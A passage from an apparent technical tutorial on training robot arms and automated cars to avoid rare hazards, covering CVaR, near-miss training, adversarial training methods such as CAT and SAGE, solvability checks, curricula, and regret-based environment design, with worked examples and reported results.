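Training can also stop entirely. Suppose the arm hits a hand in 8% of its runs and each of these runs returns −10, the lowest possible score. The worst 5% of runs are all collisions, so ν is also −10 and G − ν is zero for every run in the formula. Reducing the collision rate from 8% to 7% would leave the 5% CVaR at −10, so the policy gets no credit for it. The algorithm discards the other 95% of runs, including the successful ones, from which the policy could learn how to avoid the hand.

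Engineers can avoid this by starting at α = 50%, where the worst half of runs includes some with collisions and some without, so the formula can separate the two. They can then lower α step by step as collisions get rarer, reaching 5% only when the collision rate is below 5%.

To reduce the waste, engineers can also oversample the scenarios that lead to bad runs. Suppose the worst 5% of runs all come from a recognizable 5% of layouts. If the simulator draws these layouts half the time, each such run gets an importance weight of 0.1, and 500 of the 1,000 runs are useful instead of 50. To find ν, the algorithm sorts the runs from worst to best and adds up their weights until they reach 5% of the total. The cross-entropy method can keep adjusting the proposal distribution as the policy improves and its weak points change. Oversampling makes learning more efficient without changing the objective,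 so α alone still determines how cautious the policy becomes. But it works only if the layout largely determines which runs go badly, because if bad runs are mostly a matter of chance, no choice of layouts will produce many more of them.

### Crashes and near misses

All of these methods need some failures, and successful training makes failures rarer. In the jug example, learning from the hidden hands alone takes about 8,200 runs per update at first, and about 82,000 once the danger is ten times rarer. According to Liu and Feng's preprint, an automated car as safe as a human driver would drive about 100 million miles for each fatal accident. A training method that relies on crashes can therefore stall for lack of data before the car is safe enough.

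Liu and Feng propose adding near misses, in which the car avoids a crash, to training. They argue that the gradient must reflect rewards as well as penalties. A crash shows that braking gently was wrong, but not whether the car should have braked hard or swerved, while a near miss contains a manoeuvre that worked. The difference is even larger for a policy that learns by imitation, since a crash offers nothing to copy. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes a related argument about crash prediction, and proposes generating plausible near misses to learn what could have happened under slightly different circumstances.

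A 2026 study in *Nature Communications* applied this idea to training the car itself. Liu's group had previously used dense reinforcement learning, which removes uncritical moments from the data, to train the simulated traffic around a car. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, engineers usually respond to a weakness by training on more crash data, but new failures often then appear elsewhere, which Liu calls the seesaw problem. Training on both crashes and near misses was more effective. Near misses were also easier to collect because they occurred about a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated tests. The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, a notice from one of the study's funders, adds that the method generates these situations in simulation and gives them priority in training.

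The announcement reports a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance at Mcity, the university's test track, but gives neither the baseline nor the test conditions. The baseline could be the policy before training or one trained only on crashes, and the second comparison would be much more informative about the value of near misses. A picture caption gives the figure as "up to 90%", so it may be the best of several results. The estimate would also be imprecise if there were few crashes. If the car crashed ten times before training and once afterwards in the same number of tests, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 30% to over 99%. The announcement also mentions a 99.9% reduction in test miles, but that comes from the group's earlier work on testing. *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"* (2024), a code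 release from the same university's traffic laboratory, probably belongs to this study, so others may be able to repeat the simulated part.

How much near misses help should depend on the reward function. If the reward depends only on whether the car crashed, and near misses outnumber crashes by a thousand to one, a near miss scores almost the same as the average critical run. G − b in the policy-gradient formula is then close to zero, so each near miss has little effect. A reward that falls as the gap gets smaller would let the policy learn from every near miss. Even with a plain crash penalty, keeping near misses in the training set can make it less likely that fixing one crash will cause another, because the policy handles these situations by only a small margin.

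If a robot arm passes two centimetres from a person's fingers and the reward counts that as a full success, training makes the same movement more likely. Imitation has the same effect if engineers add the run to the demonstrations unchanged. A penalty for passing people closely or quickly would let the robot learn from the near miss to keep further away.

The simulator can also produce near misses deliberately. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) trains an automated car to evade an attacking vehicle that aims for near misses, and then to return to normal driving. According to the paper, the attacker in most work of this kind tries to cause a collision. An attacker that always caused a crash would give the car no successful escape to learn from. The design draws on an idea from the psychology of learning, that people learn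 well from a partner slightly more capable than they are.

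## Training against an adversary that creates hazards

Training a car against an attacking vehicle is one case of a more general method, in which an adversary creates hazards while the policy learns to handle them. Because the policy improves during training, the adversary has to keep looking for new weaknesses, unlike in adaptive stress testing, where only the adversary learns.

### A game with two learners

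At the table, the policy π moves the arm and the adversary ν moves the simulated hand. At each step the policy receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r, which makes this a zero-sum game. The training objective is

max over π of min over ν in N of E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, xₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the simulator, aₜ is the arm's action, xₜ is the adversary's action and N is the set of permitted adversaries, such as those that move the hand no faster than 1.5 m/s. The inner minimum is the lowest average return that any permitted adversary can force on a given policy. The outer maximum is the highest value of that minimum across all policies. If training found the policy that achieves it, no permitted adversary could push that policy's average return below the max-min value.

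Computing the inner minimum exactly is impractical for neural networks, so the algorithm alternates between the players:

1. Give both players random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary, simulate a batch of runs and update the policy to raise the return. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. Freeze the policy, simulate more runs and update the adversary to lower the return, again a fixed number of times.
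4. Go back to step 2 until neither player improves.

### The origin: forces on simulated bodies

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) brought this procedure to deep reinforcement learning. The idea comes from control theory, which treats errors in a model as disturbances from an opponent. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot feels an extra force against its feet. A policy that can withstand an opponent's pushes should therefore also cope with an inaccurate simulator.

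The researchers used five standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and making simple bodies run, swim, hop and walk. The adversary pushed at points they had chosen, such as the hopper's foot. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random starts and compared them with policies trained by the same learning algorithm without an adversary.

The best policies trained with and without an adversary scored similarly. The best walker scored 5,854 with an adversary and 5,418 without one, while the best hopper scored 3,590 with an adversary and 3,614 without one. The average policy improved more clearly in the running, swimming, hopping and walking tasks. When the team changed the bodies' mass or the friction after training, the policies trained against an adversary generally lost less reward. These tasks measured robustness rather than safety, since none of the bodies could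 hurt anyone. The study matters today mainly as the starting point for later methods.

### CAT: turning recorded traffic into collisions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training, applied the game to driving. They imported 500 real traffic scenes, each nine seconds long, from a dataset published by the robotaxi company Waymo. In each scene, their program keeps the first second of traffic and then gives one other vehicle a new path:

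1. A network trained to predict traffic proposes 32 paths for that vehicle, each with a probability.
2. The program retrieves the policy's five latest runs in the scene.
3. It compares every path with every run and notes when the two vehicles would first overlap.
4. It picks the path with the highest score and simulates the policy against it.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy, and the program stores the new run for later comparisons.

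The score of path i is

score(i) = Pᵢ · Σⱼ Qⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

Pᵢ is the predicted probability of the path, and Qⱼ is the probability that the policy takes the actions in run j. Cᵢⱼ is 0.99ᵏ if the vehicles first overlap at time step k, and zero if they never do. This gives earlier collisions more weight, because traffic predictions get less reliable further ahead.

For example, suppose the five runs have equal weights of 0.2, and ignore the time factor. A sharp cut-in with probability 0.05 that causes a collision in all five runs scores 0.05. A gentle lane change with probability 0.2 that causes a collision in only one run scores 0.04, so the program picks the cut-in. Once the policy has learned to brake and the cut-in causes a collision in only three of the latest five runs, its score drops to 0.03 and the program picks the lane change instead.

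This adversary is a selection rule, so it needs no training. It takes about three seconds per scene, compared with two and a half minutes for an earlier method that optimized the traffic directly. But it fixes the attacking vehicle's path before the run starts, so the attacker can't respond if the car does something new.

The team trained policies on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100, both as recorded and after CAT had altered those scenes to attack the policy being tested.

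| Training scenes | Recorded traffic: route completed | Recorded traffic: crash rate | Altered traffic: route completed | Altered traffic: crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 72.9% | 19.9% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 62.4% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 68.9% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 37.0% |
| CAT | 72.5% | 13.4% | 67.6% | 28.2% |

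Recorded traffic is a fairer test than the altered scenes, because CAT also produced those scenes. On recorded traffic, training with CAT cut the crash rate by about a third with almost no loss of progress. Attacks generated before training helped less, which supports adapting attacks to the current policy. Even the best policy crashed in more than one in eight recorded scenes, so these results are useful for comparing training methods but don't show that a car is ready for the road.

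### Why the players may not settle

Suppose the adversary chooses which of two jugs hides a person's hand from the robot arm's camera. The arm can reach past either jug or move slowly over both.

| Arm's path | Return if the hand is behind the left jug | Return if the hand is behind the right jug |
|---|---|---|
| Past the left jug | −10 | +1 |
| Past the right jug | +1 | −10 |
| Slowly over both | 0 | 0 |

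The slow path has the best worst case, but alternating training may never find it. If the adversary always hides the hand on the left, the arm learns to go right. The adversary then moves the hand to the right, the arm learns to go left, and the cycle repeats. The slow path is the best choice only when the arm faces both attacks in the same stage of training, with each attack appearing in more than 1 of 11 runs.

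*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) explains why a single adversary rarely provides such a mixture. The adversary's network usually outputs one action plus random noise at each step. In the paper's example, a robot walks east while the adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from one side, the robot learns to lean against it and may become unstable when the wind stops. If the wind varies randomly from step to step, it cancels out on average. Neither kind of wind prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

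They also swapped adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Each policy scored well against the adversary it trained with but very badly against the others, even though all the adversaries were allowed the same strength. An engineer who looked only at the final training return would have missed this.

The updates themselves can be unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that alternating greedy updates between the players could easily destabilize even systems with linear motion and quadratic costs, which are among the simplest in control theory. The adversary may also stop improving. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, calls this the weak adversary dilemma and warns that the policy then overfits to the attacks it has already faced.

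### Too strong, or after the wrong harm

The opposite problem is an adversary that wins every time. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that disturbing a hard-to-stabilize system is easier to learn than controlling it. At the table, an adversary that could put the hand inside the closing gripper at any moment would make every run return −10, so no action would look better than another. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, warn that such training can make a policy drive too conservatively instead of teaching it to avoid accidents.

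An adversary can also miss harms that its objective leaves out. Zhang, Li and colleagues show that minimizing the return is equivalent to maximizing the probability of a collision if the car always heads for its destination and a crash ends the run. Their adversary therefore doesn't look for scenes in which the car runs off the road or brakes hard enough to injure a passenger. It also controls only vehicles, so it never sends a pedestrian or cyclist into the car's path. A similar adversary at the table would keep moving the hand into the robot arm's path, but would never place a cup where the arm could spill hot tea on the hand.

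*Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the related objection that the riskiest training scenarios do not necessarily improve the policy most. *Keep on Going* gives the adversary a separate reward for safety failures, in addition to its reward for lowering the policy's return, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Engineers can use such a reward to specify the harms they care about, but the adversary will still ignore any they leave out.

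### Limiting the adversary

The simplest protection is to cap the adversary's strength. Vinitsky and colleagues limit the adversary's action to a quarter of the robot's range and add it to the robot's own action. Pinto and colleagues describe the maximum force allowed as a substitute for the α in CVaR, since a stronger adversary concentrates training on worse outcomes. Zhai and colleagues instead constrain the adversary, aiming to keep the system stable during training.

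Another approach is to start with a weak adversary and strengthen it gradually, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) proposes. The adversary's choices are nearly random at first and become more deliberate as training goes on. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied this to a robot avoiding a moving obstacle. During training, the robot succeeded more often than one trained with the 2017 method, but this is weak evidence by itself because each robot faced its own adversary and one adversary was deliberately easier. The more informative test used obstacles that had not been in the training maze, including a skilled adversarial one and two fixed ones placed at random.

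*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) does without a second learner by estimating the worst-case return from runs already collected during ordinary training. The method covers disturbances to the policy's inputs, such as sensor errors, so it wouldn't replace an adversary that changes the scene itself by moving a person's hand. In the paper's benchmarks, it achieved the highest worst-case returns and trained faster than the other robust methods.

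### Using several adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues train a population of adversaries with different random starting parameters. Each run uses one adversary chosen at random, and the algorithm updates each adversary only on the runs it took part in. In the jug example, one adversary could hide the hand on the left and another on the right, which would make the slow path the best choice. If the arm began to favour one side, the adversary on that side would do better.

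They tested this on three simulated bodies, with ten training runs for each method. The table gives the average reward in tests with combinations of friction that did not occur in training.

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
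| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries clearly helped the hopper and the half-cheetah but made little difference for the ant. The method doesn't force the adversaries to differ, so they may all learn the same attack. Adding adversaries also leaves fewer runs for each one. Perhaps for this reason, the hopper's test reward tended to decline after rising as the number of adversaries increased to three.

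Domain randomization did better than the populations of adversaries on two bodies and much worse on the third, the half-cheetah, which had learned to run well at low friction in a way that made it worse in other conditions. With a different friction range, domain randomization became the most robust method for that body too. Engineers who train against a population don't have to choose such a range, but they still have to decide what the adversaries may do.

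### Penalizing implausible attacks

CAT multiplies the probability of a path by the chance that it causes a collision, so it selects an unlikely manoeuvre only if a collision is much more likely to result. Stoler and colleagues found that its attacks can still be unrealistic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) introduces SAGE, which subtracts a penalty for implausible motion from the adversary's reward and treats the road layout as a hard limit. Against a car that repeated its recorded path, SAGE's most aggressive setting caused a collision in 76% of scenes, compared with 95% for CAT, but its vehicles crossed road lines far less.

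### Policies that slow down or stop

Even a perfect solution to the max-min problem can be too cautious, because the formula doesn't include how likely each attack is. In the jug example, the solution is always the slow path. If a hand is behind each jug in only 1 of 1,000 runs, a fast path returns 0.989 on average and the slow path returns 0. If the adversary can make every movement lead to a penalty, the max-min policy is to stand still.

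The SAGE study measured this kind of slowing in driving policies. It tested them in scenes from its own most aggressive adversary.

| Training scenes | Average speed | Route completed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 8.77 | 62% | 44% |
| CAT | 6.85 | 58% | 37% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 5.99 | 50% | 33% |
| SAGE | 8.98 | 69% | 31% |

The CAT policy drove 22% slower than the policy trained on recorded traffic, and the policy trained on hand-written attacks drove 32% slower. The SAGE policy had fewer collisions without slowing down, though slowing down can be the right response to aggressive traffic. The SAGE policy also had an advantage in this test because it had trained on the same kind of attack. In scenes generated by CAT, the CAT policy had slightly fewer collisions than the SAGE policy and completed about as much of the route as the policy trained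 on recorded traffic.

Part of the apparent safety gain comes from policies completing less of each route. In the recorded traffic of the original CAT study, training against hand-written attacks reduced the crash rate by 22%, but the policy also completed less of each route. Dividing the crash rate by the share of the route completed shrinks the reduction to about 8%. For CAT, the same calculation still gives a 32% reduction. Mei and colleagues repeated the CAT training and found that crashes in ordinary traffic fell from 18.7% to 16.0%, while route completion rose slightly, from 73.7% to 75.7%. This suggests that adversarial training doesn't have to make a policy overly cautious in ordinary traffic.

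These averages can be the same for a car that drives a little slower everywhere and one that sometimes stops and never starts again. Counting the runs in which the car stays stopped on a clear road would reveal the second behavior.

The share of challenging scenes in training also matters. *VILTA* (2026) compared training with one challenging scene for every 2, 4, 8 or 16 ordinary ones. One for every 8 gave the best trade-off, and performance was worse at both ends of the range.

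## Choosing hazards that are solvable and suited to the policy's skill

Adversaries and search algorithms produce some hazards that no robot could avoid. Others are avoidable but far too hard for the current policy, and many become easy as training goes on. All of these waste simulation time, so engineers check whether each hazard is avoidable and try to match its difficulty to the policy's current skill.

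### Why impossible and easy hazards teach little

Suppose a run returns 1 if the arm avoids the person's hand and 0 if the arm hits it. If the collision is unavoidable, every run returns 0 and the policy has nothing to learn from, as with an adversary that always wins. The same is true if the hand rests at the far end of the table and every run returns 1.

The policy learns most between these extremes. Let a single parameter θ set the chance p that the arm takes the safe path, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average return is then p, and its gradient is

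dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

The arm's success rate multiplied by its failure rate is 0.25 when it succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

Unavoidable hazards can also harm training. If later rewards count for less, delaying a collision slightly raises the return, so the arm may learn to slow down near hands it could have passed safely. Mei and colleagues warn that unsolvable scenarios can even make training collapse. An unavoidable collision is still useful if the penalty depends on its force, because the policy can learn to slow down before contact.

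### The solvability condition

Mei and colleagues call a scenario x solvable if

max over π in Π of J(π, x) ≥ δ

Here Π is the set of all possible policies, J(π, x) is the average return of policy π in the scenario, and δ is the lowest return that counts as safe. This condition requires only that some policy could do well, whereas the condition in *RedVLA*, read literally, required the policy under test to complete the task.

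A scenario in which the arm can only stop and wait may fall below δ if J includes task progress, but it would pass if J measures only safety. The robot must also be able to meet the safety condition. A person can always touch a stationary arm, so if any contact counts as a failure, an adversary that controls the person's hand can make every scenario unsolvable. Forbidding only contact above a certain speed or force avoids this.

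Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, define solvability for each moment of a run instead of the whole scenario:

V(s) = min over π of max over t of h(sₜ)

The function h is positive when another vehicle is closer than a set safety distance and negative otherwise. If V(s) ≤ 0, at least one policy could keep that distance from state s onward. These states form the largest feasible region, and a run that leaves it can no longer stay safe.

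Checking at every moment that a hazard is still solvable can keep a policy from learning caution. A gripper moving fast toward a hand two centimetres away may be unable to stop, although it could have approached more slowly. If the adversary must back off whenever the robot's own speed has made a collision unavoidable, the policy may never experience the collisions that moving too fast causes. Checking instead whether the robot could have avoided the collision from the start of the scenario keeps such hazards in training.

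### How engineers check it

The most direct way to check that a scenario is solvable is to let an expert controller try it. Mei and colleagues use an expert that is given the exact future path of every other vehicle. It brakes when it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a vehicle is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. If the expert gets through, the scenario is solvable. The scenario may still be solvable if the expert crashes, because this expert steers only to follow its lane, not to avoid collisions.

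An expert with privileged information can also solve a scenario too easily. In the example of the hand hidden behind a jug, an expert that knows about the hand goes round it. The scenario counts as solvable, but the policy can solve it only by taking care around every jug, which slows it down in all the runs where no hand is there.

A planner can search for a safe path without a good controller. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) count a robot navigation maze as solvable if a path to the goal exists. When a maze has several robots, they check each robot's path separately, which doesn't rule out the robots blocking one another. Planning around a moving hand is harder because the planner must decide when the robot's arm will be at each point as well as where it goes.

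Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, use the physical limits of braking and steering instead. Two cars driving toward each other can stop in time only if the gap between them is at least

d = v₁²/(2a₁) + v₂²/(2a₂)

where v is each car's speed and a its strongest braking. At 15 m/s and 7.5 m/s², d is 30 metres. If the gap is smaller, the method also calculates how far the car could move sideways before impact. With a gap of 24 metres the cars meet in 0.8 seconds, and a relative sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² moves them 1.6 metres apart, which may be enough to miss. The check needs no expert, but a formula for two cars can overlook a third car or a wall in the escape path.

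Ruan and colleagues trained an adversary to cause crashes while staying within these limits, then fine-tuned a driving policy on the resulting scenarios. On routes held out from training, the policy's collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after fine-tuning on scenarios from another generator, ChatScene. ChatScene's scenarios worked better for obstacles on the road but worse for lane changes and left turns. The two generators differ in more than their treatment of physical limits, so this comparison can't isolate the value of solvability. The team fine-tuned a separate policy for each of eight traffic situations, and a single policy for all eight might do worse.

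Chen and colleagues estimate the feasible region with a neural network trained on safe and unsafe recorded runs. They use recordings from several driving programs because runs from a single program show only which dangers that program can escape, a limitation that *SaFeR* (2026) also notes. By this estimate, 36–66% of the hazards from unconstrained adversaries were infeasible, compared with 27–31% for an adversary trained to respect the region. Yet the tested car crashed in only about 5% of its runs against that adversary, so the estimate probably rejects many hazards that a car can survive. One reason is that it counts coming within the safety distance as a violation, even without a collision. Chen and colleagues also report that the estimated region was unstable because they had limited data.

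### From easy to hard

The simplest schedule is a series of stages set by hand. At the table, the simulated hand might move at 0.2 m/s in the first stage, 0.7 m/s in the next and 1.5 m/s in the last. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses such an ordering but moves to a slightly harder scenario only once the policy's average return reaches a threshold. If that doesn't happen within a set number of attempts, the algorithm abandons the sequence and starts again from an easy scenario. This limits the time lost on impossible hazards, but it also abandons solvable ones that take a long time to learn. Liu and Chen tested the method on grid mazes and a simulated two-legged walker, tasks in which failures don't harm people.

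Automatic domain randomization widens the ranges of the scenario parameters as the policy improves. OpenAI developed it to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, as described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Each parameter starts at a single value, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick one parameter and fix it at the upper or lower end of its current range.
2. Draw all other parameters at random from their ranges and run the policy.
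3. After enough runs at that end, compute the average performance.
4. Move that end outward if the average is above a high threshold, and inward if it is below a low one.

In a simpler task, turning a block, the real hand averaged 2.7 successful turns in a row after training on hand-tuned ranges and 13.3 after equally long training on ranges set automatically. A longer and larger training run raised this to 32 out of 50. The best Rubik's Cube policy used a cube with built-in sensors and completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials. Growing the ranges during training mattered, as did their final width. Policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed them further.

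Simulator training later became the most common method for multi-fingered hands. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reports that 54 of 113 methods for these hands use reinforcement learning in a simulator, though since 2024 more of the new methods learn from human demonstrations.

Automatic domain randomization is less suited to finding rare hazards. It tests one end of one parameter's range at a time and samples the other parameters uniformly, so the policy gets no extra practice on dangerous combinations in the middle of the ranges. Because it uses only average performance, it can also accept ranges in which a small share of scenarios is impossible.

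Sampling by past success chooses individual scenarios instead of ranges. Rutherford and colleagues score each scenario by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate in it. They interpret p as the chance of a useful success and 1 − p as the room left for improvement, so the product is the expected improvement. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. By default, their algorithm runs the current policy in 5,000 random scenarios for 2,000 steps each and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. It then makes 50 training updates, drawing half of the scenarios from this set and half at random, before scoring a new batch. Each round of scoring takes ten million simulator steps, which is practical only in a very fast simulator.

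### What the sampling weight does

A common alternative is to weight each scenario by its failure rate, 1 − p. The table compares the share of training that four scenarios would get under each rule if they were the only ones.

| Success rate p | Weight 1 − p | Share of training | Weight p(1 − p) | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 38% | 0.02 | 5% |
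| 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 0.25 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.09 | 25% |

If the scenario with p = 0 is impossible, weighting by 1 − p devotes 39% of training to it, and that share grows as the policy masters the others. Rutherford and colleagues saw this effect in robot navigation. Weighting by 1 − p worked as well as weighting by learnability when they sampled only solvable mazes, but did poorly when they sampled from all mazes, because it favoured the unsolvable ones.

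Selecting scenarios by learnability excludes impossible ones without a separate solvability check. But it also excludes solvable scenarios that the policy has never solved, and gives very little weight to those it solves 2% of the time. Measurement error makes this worse, because a policy with a 2% success rate has an 82% chance of failing all of ten runs, which makes the scenario look impossible. Engineers can help the policy start solving these scenarios by training it on easier versions first, for example with a slower hand, and then measuring again.

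Both rules give little practice to scenarios where the robot rarely fails. If the arm still hits the hand in 1 of 1,000 runs of a scenario, both rules give that scenario a weight of about 0.001. Under learnability, it gets 1/250 as much practice as a scenario with p = 0.5, although few people would accept an arm that hits them once in 1,000 meals. Ten test runs of the scenario would also have a 99% chance of showing no hits.

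The success rate p depends partly on how much the scenario leaves to chance, so engineers can recover these failures by leaving less to chance. Suppose all the collisions happen when the hand moves unusually fast, and p is 0.999 when the speed is random. If engineers make speed a scenario parameter, a search can find the fast version, in which p may be close to zero. Engineers can also multiply either weight by the severity of the harm, since a bruise and a crushed finger otherwise count the same.

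Chance can also make a scenario seem more learnable than it is. If a glass slips from the gripper half the time whatever the policy does, p stays at 0.5 and the scenario keeps the highest possible weight even though the policy has nothing left to learn from it. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their score to deterministic scenarios that end in either success or failure.

### AlignADV: solvable hazards and predicted success

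Mei and colleagues' method, AlignADV, combines a generator tuned toward solvable hazards with a network that predicts the policy's success. They used 480 recorded nine-second traffic scenes, 382 for training and 98 for testing.

The generator starts as an ordinary traffic-prediction network that proposes 32 paths for a nearby vehicle. The privileged expert drives against each path, which counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. The team then pairs a solvable path τ⁺ with an unsolvable one τ⁻ from the same scene and tunes the network with direct preference optimization, a method also used to train language models. For each pair it minimizes

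−log σ(β · [log G(τ⁺)/G₀(τ⁺) − log G(τ⁻)/G₀(τ⁻)])

G and G₀ are the probabilities that the tuned and original networks give a path, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is 0.05. The loss falls as the solvable path becomes more probable relative to the unsolvable one. If all 32 paths are unsolvable, the team prefers those on which the expert gets further. During training, the method picks the proposed path most likely to cause a collision with the current policy, as CAT does.

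The second network predicts whether the current policy will succeed in a scene, without running it there. One of its inputs is a "behavioural fingerprint", the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 fixed test situations. The others are the actions the policy would take at 20 moments from an earlier policy's run in the same scene, and estimates of how good those actions are, from the policy's own training and from two expert policies. The network was right 72.9% of the time, and 88.5% of the tenth of cases it rated most likely to fail did fail. Removing the fingerprint lowered accuracy only to 72.8%, although Mei and colleagues call it essential. Removing either form of the estimates lowered accuracy to about 70%.

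The method samples scenes with weight 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the predicted success rate, and updates the weights every 25,000 steps over one million steps of training. This weight is different from the p(1 − p) score, although the paper describes the method as guided by learnability. The method relies on the generator to exclude impossible hazards. A hand-set schedule also raises the chance of creating a new hazard from zero at the start of training to 90% at the halfway point.

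The table gives average crash rates and their standard deviations over several training runs.

| Training hazards | How scenes are chosen | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded traffic) | At random | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 |
| Ordinary adversary (CAT) | At random | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 |
| Solvable | At random | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |
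| Solvable | By fixed difficulty | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 35.50% ± 4.37 |
| Solvable | By past success | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 34.97% ± 1.85 |
| Solvable (full method) | By predicted success | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 |

The full method reduced crashes in normal traffic by 26% compared with the ordinary adversary. The policy also completed more of each route, 79.3% compared with 75.7%, so it didn't avoid crashes by standing still. Most of the improvement came from choosing scenes by predicted success. Switching to solvable hazards lowered the crash rate by only 1.2 points, about one crash in the 98 test scenes, which is well within the variation between training runs.

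Choosing scenarios by past success did no better than choosing them at random. Mei and colleagues argue that old results go out of date as the policy changes. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this by measuring every scenario afresh, but that takes many more simulated runs, so prediction is most attractive when the simulator is slow.

AlignADV reached a crash rate below 16% in 564,274 training steps, 40.6% fewer than the ordinary adversary needed. The 16% threshold favors AlignADV because it is almost exactly the ordinary adversary's final crash rate. The step count also excludes the simulations used to prepare the two networks.

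Solvable hazards alone cut the steps needed to reach the 16% threshold by 27%. The paper attributes the benefit of solvable hazards to ordinary adversaries producing too many impossible ones. But by its own test, only 606 of the original generator's paths, about 4%, were unsolvable, and tuning reduced that to 20, or 0.13%. If unsolvable hazards only wasted time, removing them should save about 4% of the steps spent on hazards, which is too little to explain the 27% reduction.

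The 4% figure may understate the problem. The counts match 32 paths in each of 480 scenes, so they probably cover every path the generator proposed, while training uses only the one most likely to cause a collision. The 606 unsolvable paths are enough to put at least one in every scene, so the unsolvable share of the paths used in training could be anywhere from almost none to almost all. The paper doesn't report that share. Tuning may also have helped in another way, for instance by favouring attacks that leave the car more room. Using the expert's test to filter the original generator's paths before choosing one would show how much of the benefit comes from solvability itself.

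The 85% rule is a more serious limitation for training caution. If the only safe response is to stop and let another vehicle pass, the expert may not cover enough of its route in nine seconds, so the generator learns to avoid generating that hazard. A robot arm trained this way would practise reaching around people but rarely waiting for them.

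## Regret as the measure of a useful training environment

A success rate alone can't show whether a scenario is impossible or depends on pure chance. Regret compares the policy with the best that any policy could do in the same scenario:

Regret(π, x) = max over π′ of J(π′, x) − J(π, x)

Here J(π, x) is the average return of policy π in scenario x. If every policy hits the hand equally hard, or if the glass slips half the time whatever the arm does, the two terms are equal and regret is zero. Regret is large only in scenarios where another policy would have done much better.

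Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to introduce unsupervised environment design (UED), the automatic choice of training scenarios according to a score. Engineers supply a simulator with adjustable parameters, and an algorithm called the designer chooses the settings on which the policy trains. Domain randomization is the simplest case, in which every scenario has the same score. Dennis and colleagues propose a designer that looks for the highest regret, which gives the minimax-regret objective:

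min over π of max over x of Regret(π, x)

The inner maximum is the largest gap, across all scenarios, between a policy's return and the best return achievable in that scenario. The outer minimum selects the policy whose largest gap is smallest. The rule comes from decision theory, where Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 for choices in which the possible situations are known but their probabilities are not.

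### A delivery robot in three rooms

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, drive slowly or stay put. The room ahead may be clear, a person may step out from behind a cupboard, or a locked door may make the delivery impossible. The robot has to choose before it knows which of these situations it faces.

| Policy | Clear room | Person steps out | Locked door | Lowest return | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
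| Drive fast | 10 | −100 | −1 | −100 | 106 |
| Drive slowly | 8 | 6 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The best returns in the three rooms are 10, 6 and 0. Driving fast when a person steps out therefore has a regret of 6 − (−100) = 106. Of these three policies, staying put has the best worst-case return, because any attempt at the delivery loses a little at the locked door. Driving slowly has the smallest maximum regret. The locked door adds little to regret because no policy can earn anything there.

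Maximizing the average return would require knowing how common each room is. Ignoring the locked door, driving fast has the higher average return if a person steps out in fewer than 1 of 54 rooms. Minimax regret selects driving slowly no matter how rarely a person steps out.

### The price of harm

Now suppose deliveries become more valuable, so that in the clear room driving fast returns 200 and driving slowly returns 80. The table gives the new regrets.

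| Policy | Clear room | Person steps out | Locked door | Greatest regret |
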